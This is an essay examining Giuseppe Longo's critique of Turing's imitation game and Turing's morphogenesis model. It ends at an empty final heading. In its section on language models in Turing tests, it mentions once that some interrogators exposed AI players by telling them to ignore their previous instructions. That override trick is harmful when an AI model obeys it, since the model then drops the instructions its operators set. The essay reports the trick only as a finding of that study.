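# Giuseppe Longo's reading of Turing's imitation game and morphogenesis paper

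## What Turing wrote in 1950 and what Longo takes from it

Giuseppe Longo is an Italian mathematician and philosopher of science at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, and at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris. Since 2002 he has argued that many people misunderstand Alan Turing, the English mathematician who helped to found the theory of computation, when they credit him with the idea that the brain is a computer. Longo says that Turing denied this in the same 1950 article that people cite for it, and that in 1952 he published a model of biological form that uses continuous quantities and contains no program.

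Longo came to the question as a computer scientist. He taught in Pisa for fifteen years, then worked in the United States before moving to Paris. In *A Dialogue about Computations and Natural Sciences with Professor Giuseppe Longo*, an interview with Calude, he recalls spending most of his working life on type theory and the lambda-calculus, a notation for computable functions devised by the logician Alonzo Church in the 1930s. He also wrote on category theory, the general mathematics of structures and the maps between them. According to his short CV, he turned to the foundations of physics and biology between 1999 and 2002.

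Longo's argument about Turing began as a lecture in Rome in June 2002. *Laplace, Turing et la géométrie impossible du "jeu de l'imitation"* (2002) set it out at length in the journal *Intellectica*, which also printed commentaries and his reply, *Réponse : continu vs. discret mathématiques et régimes de causalité* (2002). An English version, *Laplace, Turing and the "Imitation Game" Impossible Geometry* (2008), is a chapter of the collection *Parsing the Turing Test*. A paper on Schrödinger and Turing followed in 2009. Longo then wrote *What is Turing's Comparison between Mechanism and Writing Worth?* (2012) and *Actualité de Turing* (2020) with the philosopher Jean Lassègue. *The Organism Is a Theory* (Longo and Nocek, 2025) reprints his 2019 "Letter to Alan Turing". The latest piece, *The dialectic between nature and culture*, is for a 2026 special issue of *Theory, Culture & Society*.

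### The calculating person and the game

In 1936 Turing was working on a problem posed by the German mathematician David Hilbert, who hoped that a mechanical procedure could decide every mathematical statement. To define "mechanical", Turing imagined a person doing sums on squared paper. The symbol in view and the person's "state of mind", of which there are finitely many, determine what the person does at any moment. The person reads the symbol, writes another, moves one square to the left or right and passes into a new state. The meaning of the symbols does not affect these steps. A device that follows the same table of rules is now called a Turing machine.

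Longo and Lassègue stress that Turing starts from a human being, who becomes a machine for the length of a calculation. Turing does this to prove that there are functions no such procedure can compute. On this reading, the machine models a person following rules, which leaves open what else a person or a brain may do.

Fourteen years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) again refers to a "human computer", who follows a book of rules with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". He introduces digital computers as machines meant to do whatever this person could do. The article, published in the philosophy journal *Mind*, opens with the imitation game.

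Three people play: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex, who sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. The interrogator questions both and must then say which is the man and which the woman. The man tries to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the woman tries to help, and Turing thinks truthful replies are probably her best strategy. Everyone communicates in typed text, ideally by teleprinter, so that voices and bodies don't reveal who is who. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He replaces "Can machines think?" with this question and allows only digital computers as the machine. Later in the article a man plays B, so the contest is between a computer and a human being. In his 2002 paper, Longo deals with that general contest and leaves aside the question of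 men and women.

### Machines that jump from state to state

Turing classes digital computers among the discrete-state machines, which pass "by sudden jumps or clicks" between clearly separate states. His example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. A table of two rules describes the motion completely. The wheel moves to the next position when the lever is off and stays where it is when the lever is on. The computer then running at Manchester had about 2^165,000 states instead of three, but the same kind of table would describe it.

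Turing grants that strictly speaking no discrete-state machine exists, because everything really moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off. We can ignore these positions because on and off are so far apart that nobody will confuse them. A switch slightly out of its off position is still off, and the displacement has no further consequences.

Longo bases most of his case on the next passage, on page 440 of *Mind*. Turing writes that, given the machine's initial state and inputs, it seems always possible to predict all future states, which he says recalls Laplace's view of the universe. He considers prediction more practicable for the machine, however. In the universe as a whole, quite small errors in the initial conditions can have an overwhelming effect later. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might determine whether an avalanche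 kills a man a year later. Turing calls it an essential property of discrete-state machines that "this phenomenon does not occur".

Longo's paraphrase slightly overstates Turing's claim by saying that exact prediction is possible even for physical machines. Turing claims only that "reasonably accurate knowledge" at one moment yields reasonably accurate knowledge any number of steps later. Longo himself thinks the claim about physical machines is partly false, since a cosmic ray or a faulty circuit very occasionally disturbs a computer.

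The prediction also requires knowing the machine's table of rules. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. The machine is therefore Laplacian in the sense that a person who knows its rules and present state can work out its future. Small changes to the data can still have large effects, since altering one digit in the store may change the whole calculation. But a digit can be read, and in the ideal machine a difference too fine to read cannot have such an effect.

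### Determined and yet unpredictable

Pierre-Simon Laplace, the French mathematician and astronomer, held that the complete state of the universe at one moment would be enough to predict all its later states. Longo accepts this as a definition of a determined system, in which a finite number of equations fixes what happens and a God who measured without error could predict the future. He thinks Laplace's mistake was to assume that small measurement errors at the start would lead to small errors in the forecast. Laplace knew that human measurements are approximate, but his assumption implied that anyone who could write down the equations could also predict the future to within the accuracy of the instruments.

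Henri Poincaré overturned that assumption in the late nineteenth century, while studying how three bodies, such as the sun and two planets, move under their mutual attraction. A few equations describe this motion completely, but Poincaré showed that they cannot in general be solved by the method that works for two bodies. Some orbits are unstable, and the paths that approach such an orbit can cross the paths that lead away from it. One crossing implies infinitely many others, so starting points very near each other may lead to quite different motions. As Longo stresses to Calude, Poincaré derived all this from the equations alone, without measuring any planets.

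In modern notation, a small initial error δ₀ in an unstable system grows roughly as δ₀·e^(λt), where t is time and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is a positive number that measures how fast neighbouring paths separate. This growth is called sensitivity to initial conditions. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ that matters, after a time of about (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ₀). Because of the logarithm, better instruments extend the forecast only a little. If errors double every second, an instrument a thousand times finer adds about ten seconds, and one a million times finer adds about twenty. A measurement in classical physics always gives an interval rather than a point, so there is always some error left to grow.

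The system is still deterministic. In his reply to the commentators, Longo says that Poincaré broadened the idea of determination, since a path now depends on both the equations and fluctuations too small to measure. On this view, a thrown die, which Laplace's physics treated purely by probability, is a deterministic system whose equations are not worth writing out.

Longo and Lassègue would like to rename the "butterfly effect" the "electron effect", after Turing's example. The current phrase goes back to Edward Lorenz's work on deterministic flows in the early 1960s, and Turing described the idea more than ten years before that. Their proposal is partly fair, but Turing gives the idea two sentences and no equations, and Poincaré had worked it out some sixty years earlier.

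### The nervous system and the number π

A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine whose table it holds. Turing points out that if the two machines played the imitation game against each other, the interrogator could not tell them apart. If he had thought the brain was a discrete-state machine, he could have used the same argument for human players, leaving only the practical work of finding the brain's table and building a large enough computer.

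The seventh of the nine objections Turing considers concerns continuity. It begins on page 451, "The nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine." His reason is that a small error about the size of the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the size of the impulse that leaves it. On Turing's own account, nothing is strictly a discrete-state machine, so the remark must mean that the nervous system is not even usefully treated as one, because the in-between values that one can ignore in a light switch matter in a neuron.

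The wording suggests that Turing is speaking for himself here, although he states his opponents' views elsewhere in that part of the article. He introduces the objection itself afterwards, with "It may be argued that", and the objection is that a discrete system therefore cannot be expected to mimic the nervous system. In his answer he concedes that a discrete-state machine must differ from a continuous one. On page 455, where he considers the idea that the whole mind is mechanical, he adds in brackets: "It would not be a discrete-state machine however."

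What he disputes is whether the difference shows. Under the conditions of the game, he says, the interrogator will not be able to take any advantage of it. He illustrates this with a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, a calculating device that represents numbers by smoothly varying physical quantities. Some of these machines typed out their answers and so could have taken part in the game. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer, but it could give the right sort of answer. Asked for the value of π, it might choose at random among five values:

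| Answer given | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3.12 | 0.05 |
| 3.13 | 0.15 |
| 3.14 | 0.55 |
| 3.15 | 0.19 |
| 3.16 | 0.06 |

The average of these answers, weighted by their probabilities, is 3.1406, against a true value of about 3.1416. The computer draws from a list without copying how the analyser works, yet its answers look like those of a slightly imprecise instrument, usually 3.14 and sometimes a hundredth or two off. Turing concludes that the interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

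It is unclear how far this carries over to a brain. The analyser's errors cluster round a correct value, which is why five probabilities are enough to describe them. Turing had just said that in a neuron small errors can have large effects, and he offers no comparable list of probabilities for such a system. But to play the game, a machine only has to give answers that some human being might plausibly give, not those a particular person would have given on a particular occasion, so Turing's reply does not depend on predicting any actual brain.

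### A discrete player against a continuous one

Longo argues that, in mathematical and physical terms, the imitation game compares a discrete system with a continuous one. The points of a discrete space are separate, like the whole numbers, while every point in a continuum has others arbitrarily close to it. For Longo, the practical difference is how we access the data. A bit is exactly 0 or exactly 1, and someone who downloads a web page from Quebec expects every comma to be there. The state of a brain, like that of any other physical system, can be known only by measurement, which gives an interval rather than an exact value.

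The interrogator and the players communicate by teleprinter, which transmits only finite strings of signs. Longo takes Turing's central hypothesis to be that this "discrete grid" hides the difference between the two players. He thinks the hypothesis is false because one can restart both players from the same conditions and see which one repeats itself exactly.

Longo criticizes Turing less than he criticizes a common interpretation of the game as proof that computer and brain are functionally equivalent. He praises Turing for stating his assumptions clearly enough for others to test them. Turing claimed no such proof, and near the end of the article he admits that he has no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

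In 2020, Longo and Lassègue take a harsher tone. They speak of a "captation d'héritage", the improper capture of a legacy, and read the 1950 article as contradicting itself by claiming both that a discrete model can describe the mind and that it cannot. This reading isn't necessary. Turing seems to have believed that the brain is not a discrete-state machine but that such a machine might still imitate a person over a teleprinter, and these two beliefs are consistent.

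Longo's reading needs one more step, from "continuous" to "sensitive to initial conditions". He takes Turing's continuous systems to be what mathematicians now call dynamical systems, and he has the unstable ones in mind. But continuous systems can also be stable. A clock's pendulum moves continuously, and anyone can say roughly where it will be in an hour. Turing writes of overwhelming effects on page 440, where he discusses the universe as a whole. Eleven pages later, he makes a more modest claim about the neuron, that an error going in may come out larger. He does not discuss whether such errors keep growing through a whole brain or whether other neurons damp them. Connecting the two passages is a natural way to read them, but the connection is Longo's own, and his conclusions about brains, though not those about turbulent rivers or double pendulums, depend on it.

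## Longo's argument that the machine can be detected

Longo detects the machine by restarting both systems from the same conditions and checking which one repeats itself exactly. He applies this test to physical systems before discussing people. The observer sees only numbers from a teleprinter or dots on a screen, and the programmer may use randomness to hide the repetition.

### Restarting a double pendulum

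A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Longo imagines a real one swinging beside a computer that solves its equations, both starting from the values 3 and 7. The two motions soon differ, but an observer can't tell from this which is the computer's, since both are equally realistic. Longo then restarts both from 3 and 7. The computer takes exactly those numbers, rounds its results in the same places and produces the same path again. The experimenter can release the real pendulum only somewhere within a small interval around 3 and 7, so after a while it follows a very different path from its first one. Longo says the difference would appear within moments with a turbulent river.

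His numerical example is the logistic map, x(n+1) = k·x(n)·(1 − x(n)), a rule that turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. The factor x(n) pushes the value up while (1 − x(n)) holds it back. With k = 4 the sequence is chaotic. Here are two sequences that start a thousandth apart:

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
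| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

Errors grow because each step of the map doubles an angle, along with any small error in it. Any number x between 0 and 1 can be written as sin²θ for some angle θ, and 4·sin²θ·(1 − sin²θ) equals sin²(2θ). The error in x grows unevenly, and on some steps it shrinks, but on average it doubles too. Since 2^10 is about a thousand, an error of a thousandth reaches order 1 in about ten steps, and an error of 10^-15 takes about fifty.

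This growth also happens inside a computer. If someone types 0.301 instead of 0.3, the results separate as they do in the table. But a stored 0.3 is the same string of bits on every run, so the computer always produces the same sequence from it.

A footnote in the English version of Longo's paper gives another example. The mathematician Alain Chenciner's web page shows simulated bodies, in groups of 3, 6, 19 and 99, that follow one another around crossed figures of eight and flower shapes under their mutual gravity. Each click restarts the same perfect orbits. Real planets could not keep to these orbits, because the pull of a small comet ten billion kilometres away would throw them off course.

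The method cannot distinguish the machine from a clock or a simple pendulum, since Longo grants that these also repeat themselves. The observer must also be able to restart both systems, which is easy in a laboratory.

### Random output

A programmer who expects the restart can have the computer print random numbers, so that no two runs agree. Turing uses the same trick in his list of probable answers for π. Longo concedes that it works when the computer imitates the most unstable deterministic systems, called Bernoulli systems. Their past doesn't help predict their future, as with dice or lottery draws, and no known method can distinguish their recorded behaviour from a random sequence.

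The logistic map with k = 4 can itself produce such sequences. If the observer learns only whether each value is below or above one half, the sequence from 0.3 begins below, above, above, above, below, below, below, above, and continues like the tosses of a fair coin. Longo points out that anyone who has the program and the starting value can still predict the sequence exactly. It must also eventually repeat, because a real computer can store only finitely many different numbers. An observer without the starting value cannot make this prediction, and would very often have to wait an extremely long time to see the sequence repeat.

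He therefore chooses a less unstable opponent. Mathematicians rank unstable systems by their entropy, roughly the rate at which they produce behaviour that can't be predicted from their past. A system with zero entropy is predictable, one with very high entropy is completely unpredictable, and in between the past has some influence on what follows. If a good mathematician divides such a system's possible states into cells and records only which cell it occupies at each moment, that record is sometimes enough to guess the law behind it. A computer printing random numbers follows no such law, so the mathematician can pick it out.

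Longo admits that there is no general method for finding the law. His argument also works best against a crude generator. A programmer could make the odds of each number depend on the numbers before it, as they do in the real system's record. Detecting that imitation would take more skill and a longer record, with the length depending on how well the programmer had chosen the odds.

### Noise added to a model

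The programmer can also combine the two tactics. The computer solves the pendulum's equations on the first run, and on the second it makes small random changes to the starting values or to each step of the calculation. The observer sees four different paths, two from the pendulum and two from the computer, and they may all look equally realistic.

Longo replies first that the computer has stopped modelling the pendulum, since a real pendulum does not change its path because someone feeds it random numbers. This objection concerns causes, so it doesn't help an observer who sees only the paths. He then suggests that a mathematician might reconstruct the laws behind the computer's two runs and find that they differ, because the second includes a noise generator. But he grants that the necessary regularities may be absent and the few available techniques may not apply, in which case the machine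 might well win.

Longo next has the computer imitate turbulence. In 1941 the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov began to treat turbulent flow statistically, assuming that it is much the same in all places, in all directions and at different scales. Real turbulence also contains whirlpools that last far longer than any such theory would predict. Purely random output fails to reproduce these, and Longo notes that nobody designs an aircraft wing that way. A computer that solves the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can produce whirlpools, but restarting it reveals that it is a computer. If the programmer adds noise to prevent this, nobody can choose in advance what the noise will do. It may only shift some loose filaments of the flow, but it may also break up a whirlpool that seemed likely to last, as a pebble thrown into it would, and an expert would notice that.

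Longo calls this last step a thesis and bases it on his earlier experience with finite-element methods, which solve equations by dividing space into small pieces. He offers no theorem and does not discuss one difficulty. By his own account, the real river takes a different course the second time because of differences too small to measure. The programmer could change only the computer's starting values, by equally small random amounts. A whirlpool that survives such differences in the river should also survive them in an accurate simulation. The observer might still find faults in the equations or in how the computer solves them, but those faults would be present even without the random changes.

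### The mistake Longo finds in Turing

In the English version, Longo considers Turing mistaken in claiming that reasonably accurate knowledge of a machine's state stays reasonably accurate. He writes that one can build a discrete-state machine in which a change of 10^-15 in the first value leads to results that differ by 1 in fewer than fifty steps. Someone who knew the first value only approximately would soon know nothing useful about the later ones.

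Longo calls the mistake minor and understandable, since hardly anyone in 1950 had computed long sequences from nonlinear equations. He names one exception, a short 1947 paper by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam. But he traces Turing's confidence in the imitation game to the same error, the belief that looking at an unstable system through a coarse grid makes it controllable.

Whether Turing was wrong depends on what he meant by the state. If "reasonably accurate knowledge" means knowing the positions of the machine's switches well enough to tell on from off, that knowledge gives every digit exactly, and Turing's sentence is true of any machine in working order. He was speaking of physical machines at that point, which favours this reading. If the state is instead the number that the digits represent, as in Longo's example, the sentence is false. The game does not depend on which reading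 is right, since the computer need not predict the other player.

### Pitrat's and Kayser's objections

Two French researchers in artificial intelligence, Jacques Pitrat and Daniel Kayser, commented on the paper when it appeared. Pitrat objected that real programs are often unrepeatable because their environment changes, servers fail, some bugs occur only intermittently, and parallel processes may finish in a different order. In *Réponse*, Longo (2002) fully agrees with Pitrat about practice and adds two examples. When astronomers moved their large calculations to the programming language Fortran in the 1960s, different compilers introduced different errors. A complex routine repeated 10^15 times will also almost certainly go wrong somewhere.

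Longo replies that the theory of computation treats all this as accidental. Programmers work hard to remove it, and customers expect software to run identically each time. The theory of dynamical systems, by contrast, began with Poincaré's theorem on unpredictability and has unpredictability built into it. If computer scientists want to count disturbances as part of a program, Longo says, they should develop a theory of "perturbed" programming with comparably strong results.

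Pitrat also pointed out that hardware can supply randomness, for example from the background noise of a vacuum tube. Longo answers that a computer with such a device attached is a different machine, and a partly quantum one if the device measures the spin of a particle. This protects his claim about discrete-state machines but makes it less relevant to the game, because Turing's 1950 article treats a digital computer with a random element, such as an instruction to throw a die and store the result, as a variant of the digital computer. Turing adds that observers normally cannot tell whether a machine has a random element, because choices based on the digits of π would produce a similar effect.

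Kayser first argued that a sufficiently complicated program is also unpredictable, since nobody can read so many lines of code. Turing had said something similar. Longo replies that this is a practical difficulty, whereas Pluto's position in the far future is mathematically unpredictable. He says an astronomer who proves this tells us more than one who finds the calculation too complicated.

Kayser also objected that mathematics is not the physical world, so a contrast between continuous and discrete mathematics need not be a contrast between physical things. Longo agrees that neither kind of mathematics coincides with reality. He places unpredictability "at the interface between us and the world" and says it might recede if someone invented better mathematics in five thousand years. To support his claim about restarting, he appeals to experiment. If someone closes the sluice gates on a turbulent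 river and reopens them with the most careful mechanism available, the water will not flow in the same way. This is a good answer for rivers, but if unpredictability depends on how an observer gains access to a system, detection may too, and Turing's interrogator has far less access than an engineer at a sluice gate.

### Asking a person the same questions twice

Nobody can return a human player to the previous day's state, a problem Longo addresses in a footnote. He suggests asking the person and the machine a thousand questions, each needing a few lines of reply, and asking them all again the next day. The person will answer in different words but with a continuity of meaning, while the machine will presumably repeat itself.

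Longo says that programming the machine to vary its replies at random would be more of a swindle than a mathematical counter-strategy. He expects the "vexed question" of meaning to expose it, along with the way a living thing keeps its identity while it changes. He adds that this goes beyond the modest aims of a paper about digital machines and physics.

The footnote removes most of what made the argument distinctive. By the second day the person has slept and may remember the questions, so they are not restarting from the same state. A machine that keeps a record of the first conversation isn't restarting from the same data either, and may answer differently without any randomness. Once the replies vary, the interrogator has to judge whether they make sense together. Turing's game was always meant to test the ability to give such replies, and no theorem about unstable systems implies that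 a computer must lack it.

In 2002 a programmer might have produced the variation by shuffling stock phrases. A modern language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, given the text so far, and the software usually draws one at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Two replies to the same question may therefore be worded differently from the first sentence on and still make much the same point. The probabilities change with every word, so this method is much less crude than drawing from Turing's fixed list of values for π.

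### Language models in the imitation game

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with three parties, as Turing described it. An interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The software delayed the AI's messages according to their length, so that interrogators could not identify it by its speed. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. They played 1,023 games that counted.

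The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. In some games they told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had picked this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The percentages below are the share of games in which the interrogator took the AI for the human.

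| System | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Turing forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5 with the persona, interrogators were right 27% of the time. Without it, they were right about 64% of the time, which still meets Turing's forecast, although the students did clearly better than chance. Newer models have since replaced all the language models in the trial.

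A score of 73% is also odd evidence that the two players were indistinguishable, because interrogators who saw no difference would have split about evenly. The actual interrogators were responding to something they took for a sign of humanity. An interrogator who knew these results might do better by choosing the less convincing player, though this might stop working if someone changed the prompt.

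The trial does not test Longo's thousand questions. The typical game had eight messages in a little over four minutes, and no interrogator returned the next day. Interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Jones and Bergen found that the most successful approaches, though uncommon, were to say something strange or to try a known trick for disrupting a language model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions. These interrogators were looking for a mistake in the conversation, and exact repetition would have helped them little.

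### What a restart would need

A language model is still a program on a digital computer, and Longo is right that such a program can repeat itself. Its random draws usually come from a pseudo-random generator, which computes them from a starting number called the seed. Given the same model, input text and seed, and the same arithmetic in the same order, the computer will produce an identical reply.

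In ordinary use the seed changes from one reply to the next. The arithmetic may change too, even when the software always picks the most likely word instead of drawing one at random. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can affect the result. In the usual double-precision format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A chip that adds thousands of numbers in parallel may group them differently from one run to the next, for instance because it is handling more requests at once. The difference is tiny, but if two words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the software picks, and every later word is then based on a different text. Longo had already acknowledged, in answer to Pitrat, that processes running in parallel might not repeat identically.

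An engineer can remove these variations by fixing the seed and the order of the sums, and then carry out Longo's test successfully. The interrogator at the teleprinter cannot fix either one. To the interrogator, the seed is much like the decimal places of the pendulum's position that are too fine to measure, because a small, hidden difference in the starting conditions leads to a different result. Longo's distinction between the two systems still holds, since the engineer can read the seed exactly and nobody can measure the pendulum's position exactly. But Turing's rules keep the interrogator out of the room where the seed could be read.

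## Morphogenesis, and the difference between a model and an imitation

Two years after describing the imitation game, Turing turned to morphogenesis, the process by which a living thing acquires its shape. *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (Turing, 1952) examines how an embryo can develop from a nearly uniform ball of cells into an animal such as a horse. Longo contrasts this paper with the game because in the paper Turing tries to explain a natural process instead of reproducing its outward behaviour.

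Chemical reactions and diffusion work the same way in every direction, so a perfectly spherical embryo would stay spherical for ever. Turing answers that no embryo is perfectly spherical. Small irregularities usually die away, but if the uniform state becomes unstable they grow, and the embryo settles into a less symmetrical state. He compares this to a rod hanging from a point just above its centre of gravity, which becomes unstable and starts to swing when a mouse climbs high enough up it. In an embryo, a slow change in temperature or in the amount of some catalyst could make the uniform state unstable.

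Turing uses the word morphogens, or form producers, for the chemicals that react within the cells and diffuse between them. Diffusion normally evens out differences, as when ink spreads through water. Turing found that it can also create them, provided the chemicals diffuse at different speeds.

### Two cells

Turing demonstrates this with two neighbouring cells and two chemicals, with concentrations X and Y. Within each cell, reactions produce the first chemical at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and the second at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1. The first chemical therefore speeds up the production of both, and the second slows it down. Each chemical also flows from the cell where it is more concentrated to the other, at a rate of 0.5 times the difference in concentration for the first chemical and 4.5 times for the second, so the second diffuses nine times as readily.

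If X and Y both equal 1 in both cells, nothing changes, since 5 − 6 + 1 and 6 − 7 + 1 are both zero. Turing then gives the first cell slightly more of each chemical and the second cell slightly less:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration in the first cell | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Concentration in the second cell | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Rate of production in the first cell | +0.18 | +0.22 |
| Rate of loss to the second cell | −0.06 | −0.18 |
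| Net rate of change in the first cell | +0.12 | +0.04 |

The first cell has more of both chemicals and is gaining more. Its extra 0.06 of X grows at a rate of 0.12, and its extra 0.02 of Y at a rate of 0.04. Each rate is twice the excess, so both excesses increase as e^(2t) and double about every 0.35 time units.

A barrier between the cells would remove the instability. The excess of X in the first cell would still rise at first, to about 0.11, but Y would also rise and bring X back down, and both concentrations would return to 1. Without the barrier, much of the extra Y diffuses into the second cell, where it suppresses the production of X. If the two chemicals diffused equally fast, any difference between the cells would fade.

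The general rule uses four numbers, a, b, c and d, for the effect of small changes in X and Y on the two reaction rates. Here they are 5, −6, 6 and −7. With μ and ν for the two diffusion rates, a small disturbance grows or shrinks as e^(pt), where

(p − a + μU)(p − d + νU) = bc.

The number U measures how sharply the concentrations vary from cell to cell. When both cells change together, U is 0 and p is −1, so the disturbance dies away. When one cell gains what the other loses, U is 2 and p is either 2 or −14, and the positive value produces the pattern. Turing invented the reactions to keep the arithmetic easy and says they are unlikely to occur in nature.

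### Waves round a ring

A longer row of cells allows waves of many lengths, each with its own value of p. In the case that Turing considers most useful for biology, one wavelength grows faster than the others and forms a fixed pattern of peaks and troughs. Dawes (2016) explains in *After 1952* that this "chemical wave-length" depends only on the reaction and diffusion rates. The number of peaks on a ring is approximately its circumference divided by this wavelength.

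Turing works through a ring of twenty cells, each a tenth of a millimetre across, with a chemical wavelength of six cells. The ring has room for 3.33 peaks, so three is the most common result and four the next most common. He includes the random irregularities that arise because reactions occur between individual molecules. When n reactions are expected in a given time, the actual number typically differs from n by about the square root of n.

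He then calculated two "specimens" that differed only in these chance events. Their early patterns were irregular, but the final ones were almost indistinguishable once he renumbered the cells, which is like turning one ring until its peaks match the other's. Chance could occasionally produce four peaks instead of three if the instability developed quickly, but Turing did not think this was a serious possibility if it developed slowly.

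He suggests that such waves might determine where *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, grows its tentacles, and where woodruff grows the leaves that form rings around its stem.

### What makes it a model

In Longo's terms, Turing's theory is a model because it proposes causes. If reaction and diffusion do not shape embryos as it describes, the theory is wrong, however lifelike its patterns. An imitation, such as Turing's list of answers for π, need only deceive an observer. Longo and Lassègue draw this contrast between the 1952 paper and the imitation game, in which the machine only has to fool an interrogator.

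The paper supports this, since Turing points to facts his theory fails to explain. If waves round a ring fixed the number of petals in every flower, neighbouring numbers should be about equally common across all species, because flowers come in many sizes. But five petals are extremely common and seven rather rare. The theory also implies that a species should have equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed individuals, meaning bodies that are mirror images of each other, such as one with its heart on the left and one with its heart on the right. Human beings clearly do not divide equally. Turing calls the theory "defective to some extent" on this point and suggests a correction based on the handedness of the molecules.

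An imitation can fail too, if the interrogator notices something odd. But that failure would only show that the copy was poor, whereas the petals give Turing a reason to change his account of the causes.

### Genes and programs

Longo and Lassègue describe Turing's 1952 model as a purely material process without software. They find this significant because Turing had earlier separated a machine's instructions from its physical structure. They use the model to argue against the idea that DNA contains a program for building the organism. In their view, Turing showed that a form can arise without a prior description of it.

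Longo and Lassègue support this with Turing's choice of references. Turing cites the biologists Charles Child, D'Arcy Thompson and Conrad Waddington, none of whom thought that a complete analysis of the chromosomes would explain development. He doesn't cite Erwin Schrödinger, the physicist who had suggested in 1944 that chromosomes contain a code, or von Neumann, who by their account had given chromosomes the role of a programmer in 1951. They also pass on a report from the logician Robin Gandy, Turing's executor, that Turing disliked Julian Huxley's approach to Darwinian evolution, which combined natural selection with mathematical genetics and, they say, centred on the chromosomes.

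This evidence is weak. The paper has only six references, so the omission of any one author means little. Huxley's theory was about how populations change over generations, and someone could dislike it without having any view about programs in embryos. Turing's paper also appeared before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953 and before the work on the genetic code in 1961, according to the chronology in *Do Turing Patterns Provide a Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis?* Turing could hardly have been replying to a theory that depended on those discoveries.

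Turing gives genes an important role in his opening sentence, where he proposes a mechanism by which they "may determine the anatomical structure of the resulting organism". He assumes that genes act as catalysts and so set the speed of the reactions. With those speeds fixed, he can leave the genes out of the calculation unless he wants to compare organisms with different genes. Longo and Lassègue take his remark that the theory makes no "new hypotheses" to mean that it doesn't require genes. But Turing goes on to say that well-known physical laws are enough to explain many of the facts, which suggests that he was ruling out new laws of nature.

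A defender of genetic programs could accept the whole model and say that genes control the pattern by controlling the reaction rates. The model counts more against the belief that genes must specify each part of the body separately. On Turing's account, *Hydra* needs no list of where its tentacles should grow, because the right reaction rates will space them out. This is a good argument, but it is Longo and Lassègue's own use of the model, and Turing never makes it.

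### The word "falsification"

At the start of the paper, Turing warns that his model will be "a simplification and an idealization, and consequently a falsification". Longo and Lassègue take the last word to mean that the model refutes something. They answer that it refutes the supposed need for a genetic program, though they admit that they can only guess at the debates Turing had in mind. In *Da Giuseppe Longo ad Alan Turing*, an Italian version of his letter to Turing, Longo (2021) calls the word strange, then tells Turing, without this caveat, that the model falsifies exactly the use of programs in biology.

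Turing seems to mean only that a model that treats cells as points and ignores their internal structure gives a partly false picture of an embryo. In the next sentence he hopes that the features he has kept are the most important ones. This makes sense if he is apologizing for what he left out, but very little sense if he is announcing a refutation, so the argument about programs has to rest on the mathematics.

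### Instability without chaos

Longo and Lassègue also connect the 1952 paper to Turing's remark about the electron and the avalanche. In both, they say, a fluctuation too small to measure grows into something visible. This is true of the start of the process. Turing notes that a minute examination of an organism just after the instability begins might settle any doubt about how it will develop, but an earlier examination never could.

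Unlike in a chaotic system, the differences in Turing's ring grow for a time and then stop, and many different irregularities lead to a few similar patterns. The equations fix the distance between peaks, but noise determines where the peaks fall, so someone who knew the reaction rates could predict three evenly spaced peaks without knowing which cells would have them. Chance sometimes affects the number of peaks as well, but only in the quickly developing ring.

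Most of the mathematics is also linear, as Longo and Lassègue acknowledge. Turing assumes that the concentrations stay close to their uniform values, so he can treat the reaction rates as straight-line functions of the concentrations. Under this assumption, a disturbance can grow, shrink or oscillate, but it can't produce chaos.

The assumption fails once the pattern becomes strong, and Turing then considers what would limit its growth. In his simplest equation, a wave of height z grows at the rate pz − kz³. If k is positive, the growth stops at a height of √(p/k). If k is negative, the wave grows ever faster until some other effect stops it, such as a chemical running out. Turing calls the second case "catastrophic instability", though in his ring it ends in a stable pattern, not in chaos.

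### Rounding errors and shadows

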